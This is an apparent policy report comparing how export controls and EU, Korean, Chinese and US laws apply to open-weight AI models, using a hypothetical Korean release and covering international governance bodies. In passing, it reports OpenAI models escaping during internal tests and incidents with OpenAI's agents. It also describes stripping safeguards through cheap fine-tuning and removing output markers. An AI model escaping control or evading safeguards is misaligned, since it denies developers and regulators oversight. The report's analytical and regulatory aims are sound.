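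- Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

The restrictions in force concern chips and named companies, not published models. Several federal agencies and states have banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, but these bans affect only their own staff.

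Restricting a model would be a poor punishment for distillation. It would not remove what the model had already learned, and much of the burden would fall on downstream developers who had no part in the distillation. Putting the model's developer on the Entity List would at least penalize the company responsible, by making American chips harder for it to buy.

### Did controls make China more open?

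Critics often say that export controls pushed Chinese companies towards open models. This is plausible, because a company that might lose access to American chips and services has good reason to prefer models it can run anywhere and to share the work of improving them.

Jin and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They examined activity on GitHub around four US policy events:

- the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking
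- the first broad controls on advanced chips, in October 2022
- the expansion of those controls in October 2023
- a further revision in December 2024.

The researchers counted forks, which are copies of a project that developers make in their own accounts, and compared each week with the week before the event. In the group they associated with China, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per language-model repository, or about one extra fork a week for every seven repositories. In the group they associated with the United States, the rise was 0.012, or about one for every 83 repositories. The difference between the two groups is 0.131.

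Jin and colleagues made the same comparison for repositories unrelated to language models and subtracted the result. This helps rule out causes that would affect all software equally, such as a national holiday. The gap between the two countries was widest around the events that directly restricted access to chips.

The study still does not show that controls caused China's turn to openness, and Jin and colleagues claim only an association. The weakest point is how they assigned forks to countries. They did not know where developers lived, so they attributed every fork made before 18:00 to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub records times in UTC. If the study used those times unchanged, the "Chinese" group also includes the whole European and Indian working day and the morning in New York.

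Other events could also explain some of the increase. The study covers about five weeks around each event, and DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 revision. Developers may have copied language-model projects because of the new Chinese model rather than the change in American regulations. Subtracting the trend in other software would not remove this effect, since a new language model mostly attracts people to language-model projects.

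Another problem is that forks show that people wanted to use open software, including American software, while the argument about controls is about why Alibaba and DeepSeek chose to publish their weights. Chinese policy had supported open collaboration since at least 2015, well before the chip controls. The companies also had commercial reasons, because publishing a model is a cheap way for a little-known developer to win users abroad.

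A better test would be to compare Chinese companies that depended heavily on restricted chips with similar ones that did not, and check whether the first group published more of its models. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to think the controls encouraged some openness, but not that Chinese companies would have kept their models closed without them.

China's openness may not last either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping praised open source in July, then turned immediately to the need for security and control. Beijing could restrict the most capable releases for its own reasons, whatever Washington does.

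### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The evidence mostly supports this. The order to Anthropic was clumsy, but it cut off two models worldwide within hours because they ran on servers that one company controlled. Unpublished weights are also stored in few places, so protecting them from theft is realistic.

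Advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls seem to have limited Chinese companies' computing resources, although they did not stop DeepSeek. An August article in Just Security similarly concludes that controls on chipmaking equipment still cause costly delays but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

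Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls backfired, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of restrictions. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. DeepSeek's success is also weaker evidence than it looks, since V3 and R1 ran on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. This shows that the early rules had a loophole, which BIS closed in October 2023.

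The security an export control provides depends on how soon someone publishes an equivalent open model. Open models usually catch up with public closed ones so quickly that keeping a closed model away from foreign attackers gives defenders a few months at most, unless the model has a capability that open models are unusually slow to acquire. Those months can be very useful if companies use them to fix the flaws that the closed model finds. The November rule could lengthen the delay by making it harder to train the next open model, but it has been in force for less than three weeks.

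Export controls can help protect intellectual property by keeping model weights from being stolen. They do little to prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's answers, because a company that sells answers to the public has to let customers see them.

### Whether restrictions push activity out of sight

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves risks elsewhere instead of reducing them. People who cannot get a model or chip legally may turn to smugglers, foreign providers or unmonitored copies.

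Gomes's best evidence is a chip-smuggling case. US prosecutors broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek reported using for V3. The case shows that buyers evade controls on a serious scale, but also that the authorities can catch some of them, which they can't do with people who copy an open model's files.

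The evidence on models is weaker. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. That suggests people ignore restrictions that get in the way of their work. But the survey was about office rules on public chatbots, and an employee who breaks such a rule risks much less than a company that breaks export law.

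Gomes also argues that restricting open weights does not address the real weakness, because fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards too. In one experiment, researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. This is a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services, but it does not make the two kinds of model equally risky. OpenAI can inspect the examples a customer uploads and close the account, while nobody has that control over a model on a private computer.

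The June order should have been a good test of the argument because it made two popular models unavailable worldwide for more than two weeks. If Gomes is right, some of Anthropic's customers will have moved to unmonitored open models and stayed there. Graylin and Rosenwasser show that competitors tried to attract those customers, but not how many left. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how many foreign customers came back.

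Even without those figures, the argument is a warning about how to design restrictions. Gomes suggests that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more people where someone can check for abuse, though determined attackers would still avoid them. Gomes prefers to leave weights open and build checks into the chips, so that a chip could prove what it was running or refuse to run a very large job without authorisation. Gomes acknowledges that millions of existing chips lack these checks. Small models will also run on an ordinary laptop.

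## How national and regional rules apply to one open release

Export law mostly does not restrict a published model, but other laws apply to the people who publish it, adapt it or offer it to the public. Suppose that in December 2026 a Korean company uploads the weights of a new language model to a US hosting platform. The licence lets anyone use, change and share the model for free. A French firm fine-tunes the model and sells it as a customer-service chatbot, and a Chinese firm offers another version to the public in China.

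The Korean company would have heavier duties in Europe than in Korea or the United States, even if all its staff were in Seoul. It would have almost no duties in China, because the Chinese firm would have to do most of the compliance work there.

### Estimating the training compute

Under several laws, whether a model needs extra safety measures depends on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Developers commonly estimate this as six operations per parameter for each token of training text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

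The Korean model is a "mixture of experts", which activates only some of its parameters for each token. It has 100 billion active parameters, and the company trained it on 30 trillion tokens.

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Counting only the active parameters seems the right way to extend it to other models, because the Commission's more general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. A company can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. About 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed would need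 12 weeks to train this model.

The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, but even a figure 30% lower would be 1.26 × 10^25. The company must also count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating any private synthetic training data, including data it discarded. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model that it distilled. A developer that distils a stronger model can therefore gain some of that model's ability while reporting much less compute.

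### When the EU's AI Act applies

The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The July 2026 amendments kept this rule, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows (2026). The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training the Korean model took 180 times that many operations.

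Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public hub for direct download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The company that uploaded the model, not the hub that hosts it, is the "provider" and has the legal duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Korean company could try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding use in the EU. Meta did something similar with Llama 4, whose licence does not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models. But if the French firm then built the Korean model into a product for the EU market, the Commission would treat the French firm as the model's provider. A small company that had only done some fine-tuning could become responsible for evaluating the whole model.

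### The open-source exemption

The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some duties, unless the model has "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Korean model exceeds that threshold, so its provider loses the exemption however permissive the licence is.

| Duty | Exempt open model | Open model with systemic risk |
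|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | Yes |

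If the company had stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^24 operations and it could have used the exemption. The model might have been only slightly weaker. Eligibility does not depend on parameter count alone, although *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, puts the line at 70 billion parameters. A dense model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens would need only 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

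The threshold also misses some strong models. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, which had 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Compute is a convenient first filter because a developer can calculate it before training, but it is a poor measure of danger when some developers train much more efficiently than others.

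A model below the threshold qualifies for the exemption only if it meets three conditions.

- The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use would disqualify it, as would an extra licence for companies with many users.
- The provider must not make money from access to the model. It can sell optional support, but it cannot charge for help that people need to run the model.
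- The weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use it must be public.

The Commission lets a licence include proportionate, non-discriminatory limits on uses that would seriously threaten safety, security or fundamental rights. A model released under such a licence can count as open source for a European regulator, but it would fail the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, a widely cited American classification.

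The exemption helps small developers but leaves companies that build on their models with less information. If the Korean model were exempt, the French firm would get only the public information on the model's capabilities, limits and use. Because it is not exempt, the Korean company must also explain such things as the sources of its training data. If the French firm believes the Korean company has broken these rules, it can complain to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces them.

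### What the Korean company must do above the threshold

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25 operations. The notice can be due before training starts, because companies plan their use of chips in advance. The company must then test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any systemic risks it finds.

The Act also expects providers to keep assessing these risks for as long as the model is in use. The Korean company cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, so it can meet this duty only partly. It could study public fine-tuned versions and read reports from companies that run the model. Protecting the weights from theft matters mostly before the release, since they are public afterwards.

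The company may argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, and it would have a reasonable case. The class is for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, a level that rises over time, and the leading closed models have probably used at least ten times as much computing. The Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, along with its benchmark scores. The model's safeguards would not help the company's case, because classification depends on what the model can do. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If the company won, it would regain the open-source exemption, provided it met the three conditions.

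The outcome is hard to predict because recent open models are strong. A model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 2026 could do much more than one trained with the same number in 2023. A high score on a hacking test would weaken the company's case.

The Act may not cover accidents that happen before release. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) points out that the Act's definition excludes models used only for research or development before they are placed on the market. If the Korean model had escaped during an internal test in October, as OpenAI's models did in July, it would be unclear whether the duty to report incidents already applied. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. This helps once the model is on the market, but does not settle what happens if the company never releases it.

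### What the Code of Practice adds

Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the company a simpler way to show that it complies. The Commission will then mainly check whether the company follows the code, and may count its efforts in its favour when setting a fine. If the company does not sign, it must explain its own measures, for example by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information.

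Signing the code that the Commission helped to organise does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the law. Only a harmonised standard can create that presumption, and the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law that its research service keeps up to date. For now, the code fills much of the role that a formal standard normally would.

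Some of the code's commitments suit large companies better than small ones. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the system works. Signatories must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A Korean start-up with 40 employees might have to give one person several of these roles, which would make independent checks difficult.

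The code is more realistic about open models because, as Özcan and colleagues note, it accounts for the difficulty of monitoring a model after its developer publishes the weights. It therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

### When the French firm becomes responsible for the model

A fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the Commission looks for a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute, or 6 × 10^24 operations for the Korean model.

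Suppose the French firm fine-tunes all the active parameters on one billion tokens of customer conversations. That takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, or one thirty-thousandth of the original training compute. The firm would need to train on 10 trillion tokens to reach the limit. If it did not know the original training compute and could not estimate it, the limit would be a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, still far more than almost any fine-tuner uses.

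The Commission set the limit high to protect small developers, and accepts that few of them will reach it for now. A French firm that did would have to notify the Commission and manage the new model's systemic risks, but it would need to document only its own changes.

The one-third rule is weak because removing a model's safety training takes very little compute. A fine-tuner could publish a version of the Korean model that helps with cyberattacks while using thousands of times less compute than the limit. The Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, because the rule is only indicative. A separate test for changes that disable safeguards would be clearer, although regulators would have to avoid covering everyone who weakens safeguards by accident.

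The French firm also has duties for its chatbot, whoever is responsible for the underlying model. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are talking to an AI, and providers have had to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The open-source exemption does not apply to these rules. If the firm adapted the model to screen job applicants, then from December 2027 it would also have to follow the rules for high-risk systems.

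More than 180 organisations have signed a separate voluntary code on transparency. According to Huxiu, the signatories include the main American developers and Mistral, but none of the leading Chinese ones. The French firm could sign this code even if the developer of the model it uses had not.

### How the EU can enforce its rules

The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not roll back any duty already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so they remained in force. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce risks and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

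The EU's AI Office has started formally requesting information from providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Huxiu reports that they concerned systemic risk and went to more than 30 companies in several regions. The Commission has not published the full list.

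After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesperson warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could end access to a closed model across Europe in a day, but it would not remove copies of the Korean model that people had already downloaded.

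The AI Office's small staff may be a bigger obstacle. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit has 36 people. Open models make one part of the unit's work easier, since it can download and test them without asking the developer for access.

Responsibility would also be divided between the AI Office and national authorities. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office has sole charge of an AI system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model inside it. The French firm did not make the Korean model, so national authorities would normally supervise its chatbot while the AI Office supervised the model. If the chatbot leaked customers' data, they would have to work out together whether the fault was in the weights or in the French firm's software.

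### Korea's higher threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It also uses training compute to identify the most advanced systems, but the government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European level. The Korean model's training compute was 18% of that. With the same number of active parameters, the company would have had to train the model on about 167 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

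Above the threshold, a developer would have to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Below it, the law focuses on how companies use AI. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must tell users that they are using AI and label the output. Providers of "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in healthcare or hiring, must also manage risks, explain how the system reaches its results and provide human oversight.

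The Korean company therefore has few duties at home if it only publishes weights. If it launched its own chatbot, it would have to tell users that they were dealing with AI. The act has no general exemption for open models, but such an exemption would make little difference at this size.

The act also covers foreign companies whose activities affect people in Korea, and the largest of them must appoint a local representative. The French firm would probably be too small to need one, but it would still have to label its chatbot's answers if it served Korean customers.

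Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Europe's maximum fine is at least several hundred times higher. A Korean developer deciding how much to spend on safety tests would have good reason to start with the European rules, although enforcing a fine against a company with no assets in Europe could be slow.

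### China's support for open source

China's government promotes open models but regulates the services that companies offer to the public with them. Its State Council published the AI Plus policy in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. Jin and colleagues report that the policy calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, published a month earlier, supports open-source collaboration across borders, shared AI resources and lower barriers to using them.

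In the policy documents that Jin and colleagues analysed, the Chinese government promotes openness to get more developers and companies building on shared tools, to coordinate technical standards, interfaces and intellectual property rules, and to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Open models are therefore part of China's own effort to shape standards, and a Chinese developer that stays out of an American alliance may still follow a shared set of practices.

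This support has no direct legal effect on the Korean release. Neither policy gives a foreign model the right to operate in China. China's main rules on generative AI do not apply to the Korean company if it does not offer a service to the public there.

### China's duties on public services

The Chinese firm that launches a public chatbot has to follow the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, which apply whether the underlying model is open or closed. The firm is responsible for the content its service produces, and it must use lawful training data, protect users' information, handle complaints and stop illegal content. A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most general chatbots, also has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

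TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has turned these duties into tests. Its 2024 requirements listed 31 risks, from threats to the political system to discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden topics and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. A national standard, GB/T 45654, replaced these requirements in November 2025.

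The limit on unnecessary refusals is sensible, and many Western safety tests lack one. The Korean model would have trouble with the list of forbidden topics. It would probably answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, so the Chinese firm would have to retrain it or filter its responses, both of which the open licence allows.

Registration could be a bigger problem than content. Under the 2024 requirements, companies that used someone else's foundation model had to choose one that the authorities had already registered. If regulators still insist on this, the Chinese firm could not launch a service with the Korean model unless the authorities had registered it. Foreign companies usually solve the problem by choosing a local model. Apple, for instance, chose Alibaba's for AI features on iPhones in China.

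TC260 has also published a broader AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, which is guidance and does not set conditions for launching a service. For open models, TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities work together more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who is responsible for security, according to Tse and colleagues. This recommendation fits the Korean release better than the chatbot rules do, but the Korean company does not have to follow it.

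Since September 2025, China has also required visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content, with the same aim as the European and Korean rules. Tse and colleagues explain that open weights weaken all of these rules. The operator of a hosted model can add a marker to each output, but someone running the weights privately can leave it out, and fine-tuning can remove a marker that the developer trained into the model. Labelling rules will therefore work for the French and Chinese chatbots but won't stop anyone who sets out to deceive people.

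### Possible limits on releasing Chinese models abroad

Chinese developers may face an export restriction that the Korean company does not. Huxiu warned in August that companies seeking business in Europe could run into Chinese limits on sending the weights of advanced models abroad. China has restricted exports of certain AI technologies for speech, text and recommendation since 2020.

China does not seem to have a general ban on publishing advanced weights, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The government could still review individual releases privately or ask a company to wait, and outsiders might not find out. If the Chinese firm improved the Korean model's coding or hacking skills and wanted to publish the new weights on an American platform, it would be wise to ask the authorities first.

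### Federal policy in the United States

American policy also encourages open models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 let developers decide whether to publish weights and told agencies to make computing power easier for start-ups and academics to get. It argued that American open models could become global standards in business and research. The Department of Energy has since started the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which Jin and colleagues describe as a sign of growing interest in open models for scientific discovery.

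No federal law requires the Korean company to test its model before uploading it. In June 2026, a presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out a licensing requirement. The framework is still unpublished, so the company cannot tell whether its model would be covered.

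Early access would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one because the developer cannot fix the published weights afterwards. Foreign developers can already take part in something similar, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The Korean company could ask for the same, and the results might help it meet its European testing duty. But it might reasonably worry that a foreign government would learn about its model's weaknesses before its own government did.

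Congress is concerned about Chinese models. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The report compares them with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small and rural carriers kept buying despite official warnings because it was cheap and worked. Removing that equipment later cost billions of dollars.

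The comparison is only partly fair. Replacing a model can be much cheaper than replacing radio masts, and a company can inspect open weights and run them without any connection to China. But businesses may still struggle to find every product that contains a given model, so the committee's proposal to find out which models are in use makes sense for models from any country. The committee also wants the United States to build a competitive alternative and work with allies. A strong Korean model could help with the work with allies, although it would also compete with American models.

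Under a 2025 order, US federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A version of the Korean model that passed China's content tests would probably fail this requirement, so a company selling in both markets would need two versions.

### State laws

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the developer's later retraining as well as the original training, as Huxiu notes. Developers above the threshold must publish information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The Korean model is well below the threshold in both states.

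Illinois has also made developing a model, not just releasing it, a trigger for regulation, according to Huxiu. This could help with accidents during internal tests, which the European definition may miss.

Smaller Californian laws could affect the release more. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians, whether free or paid, have had to publish a summary of its training data. The law has no compute threshold and covers substantial changes, including fine-tuning. If the French firm offered its chatbot in California, it might have to describe its training data, even though it would not count as a model provider in the EU.

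From January 2027, California will also bar hosting platforms from knowingly offering a generative AI system for download if it does not put the required disclosures in the images, video or audio it creates. The rule would not affect the Korean model, which produces only text. But an American platform could have to remove an image model that a Korean developer had published legally at home, and users everywhere would lose that source. A state law could then act as a worldwide standard, much as a platform's default settings do.

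### Why other governments pay for open models

Many governments support open models because the leading companies have little reason to serve their languages well. India, whose constitution lists 22 languages, gives selected developers cheap access to chips through its IndiaAI Mission. One of them, Sarvam, published the weights of two models for Indian languages in 2026. Switzerland's Apertus, built by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, covers more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of its training data is not in English. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute has published the Falcon models, including versions for Arabic.

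Publishing the weights lets more people benefit from the public money spent on a model. A hospital or a small company can adapt a national model without training its own, and universities can study it. Apertus also comes with its training code and data-processing methods, so other countries can learn from how its developers built it. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold.

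Businesses often choose open models because they are cheaper. Huxiu reports that the software company Lindy cut its running costs by about 95% when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek V4, and that the Estonian company Floxy saved about 92% with DeepSeek V3. These are individual success stories, and the figures may leave out the cost of switching and of checking the new model's safety. But even a much smaller saving would matter to a public service in a poor country.

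The wish for independence grew after the United States cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026. At a G7 summit that month, in front of Trump and the heads of American AI companies, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its own AI companies as well as their European customers. Siemens has since expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and is building Qwen into its industrial software. Using Qwen can reduce a European company's dependence on the United States, but the company then relies on China for the next version.

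National models can have foreign parts too. K2 Think, an Emirati model from 2025, was a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model Qwen. Singapore's SEA-LION programme has also used Qwen as a base. In January 2026, South Korea dropped NAVER from a government competition to build a national model, partly because one component of its entry used weights from Qwen. The Korean government wanted independence, so the origin of each part mattered. A government that mainly wants a good model for a neglected language could reasonably accept a Chinese component and save money.

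Such programmes also give countries people who know how to train and test models. India or Switzerland can contribute more usefully to a safety standard if its engineers have had to decide whether to publish a model's weights.

### Duties that agree, differ and conflict

Few of these duties conflict, because they fall on different companies and each company can change its own copy of the model. The Chinese firm can add political filters without affecting the French chatbot. Conflicts arise when one version has to satisfy all the rules, or when a platform has to apply one state's rule to a file that people download worldwide.

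The bigger problem for the Korean company is that governments set different thresholds. The company could run one set of safety tests and use the results in Europe, in talks with American testers and in its public model card. However, no government has to accept another's judgement of those results, and the Chinese firm would still have to run the Chinese tests.

| Duty | EU | China | United States | Korea | Result |
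|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the training data | Public summary from all model providers | Lawful sources, checked for public services | Public summary in California | Only for high-impact AI | Mostly agree |
| Label AI-generated content | Yes | Yes | Some images, video and audio in California | Yes | Agree on the aim, differ on the format |
| Test the model for serious risks | Above 10^25 operations | Before launching a public service, mainly for content | Voluntary federal testing; state duties above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Differ |
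| Tell the government before release | Above 10^25 | Register a public service | Voluntary | Not at this size | Differ |
| Report serious incidents | Above 10^25 | Public services report illegal content | Above 10^26 in California | Incident monitoring above 10^26 | Differ |
| Take responsibility after fine-tuning | Normally above a third of the original compute | When offering a public service | Data summary in California | When offering a service | Differ |
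| Control political content | No list of forbidden opinions | Block forbidden topics | Neutrality for federal purchases | No list of forbidden opinions | Conflict if everyone uses one version |

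## How several jurisdictions could govern open models together

The Korean company had to deal with several governments, none of which was required to accept another's safety tests. Since 2024, governments have set up bodies that could coordinate this work, but none of these bodies can order a developer to test, change or withdraw a model.

| Body | Who decides | What it produces | Must anyone follow it? |
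|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Its ten members, apparently by consensus | Joint tests and guidance for evaluators | No |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Its member institutions | Research, safety evaluations, work on standards | No |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, appointed by the General Assembly | A yearly report | No |
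| UN Global Dialogue | Nobody votes; two co-chairs write the summary | A yearly meeting and its summary | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A council of member states | Nothing binding so far | Unclear |

### The network of AI safety institutes

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name in December 2025, when the UK also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazil is not a member, and Germany takes part only through the EU.

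China is not a member either. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* described China's role in the institutes' meetings and joint tests as uncertain in early 2025, and China was still not on the list of members in July 2026. The governments that test models together therefore do not include China, whose companies publish most of the popular open models.

The network finished its first guidance on good practice at a meeting in Seoul that month. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, get a model's best performance, keep records and make results comparable.

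The guidance builds on a document from the US standards agency, NIST. In February, NIST (2026) said that the network's early consensus reflected much of the work of CAISI, NIST's testing centre, and that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the network. The advice may still be good, but a developer who dislikes American influence in an industry alliance will find some in this network too.

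### China's association

The China AI Safety and Development Association was created shortly before an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI. The association is a coalition of existing institutions with its hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whereas the United States and Britain created new government bodies.

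Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described the association at the time as a loose network without a secretariat or an executive body. A foreign institute that found a fault in Qwen could tell researchers in the association, but they probably could not make Alibaba fix it.

The association's structure does not explain why China is outside the international network. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that Canada and France also built their institutes from existing centres, and both are members. Chinese and foreign experts remain in contact anyway. Tsinghua University reports a workshop with more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, India, South Korea and the United States.

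### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created both UN bodies and limited them to non-military AI. The scientific panel's 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so neither American nor Chinese experts can dominate it. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs went further and declined to recommend any policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence.

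The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and open models are one of its listed topics. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations attended the first session, in Geneva in July 2026. The co-chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, will also consult governments on priorities for international AI governance.

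The UN involves more countries than any other body in the table, but its output is the furthest from a test that a developer could run. It could still be a useful place to agree on what a test should cover.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed this organisation, known as WAICO, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed later, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from a European project that tracks Chinese standards. The 37 signatories include Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, but not Germany or the United States. Kenya is the only country in both WAICO and the institutes' network.

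Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO's tasks include aligning technical standards and encouraging countries to develop open-source AI together. Its council can decide only when two-thirds of its members are present. It must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of members present and voting is enough. If all 37 signatories join, the council will need 25 members present, and 17 votes could carry a decision.

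The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Magliveras worries that WAICO could start with only those three members, and that two of them would be enough for a valid meeting. He thinks the organisation could adopt binding rules without a new treaty, but it has not done so yet.

Tanner and colleagues report that experts who met in July at an event held by Brookings, a US research institute, saw WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments. The experts also said that few African countries had taken part, but SESEC lists 13, more than a third of the signatories.

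### A shared core of tests with local additions

Governments could agree on a core set of tests for every powerful open model and let each country add its own. The core tests might measure how much a model helps with hacking or biological weapons, how easily an attacker can hijack an agent built on it, and how much fine-tuning it takes to remove its refusals. Brazil could add tests for scams that use Pix, its instant payment system, and Kenya could add tests for mobile money scams in Kiswahili.

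The developer would supply the weights a few weeks before release, while it could still correct them. One institute would run the core tests, and an institute in another country would repeat a random tenth of them. Local experts would write and grade the tests added to the core. The participating countries would choose the core tests together, but each government would set its own required score.

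Open weights make the checking easier. Any institute can download a published model and compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes. Two institutes with the same hash know they tested the same model. They cannot be as sure with a closed model, because its provider can change it between tests.

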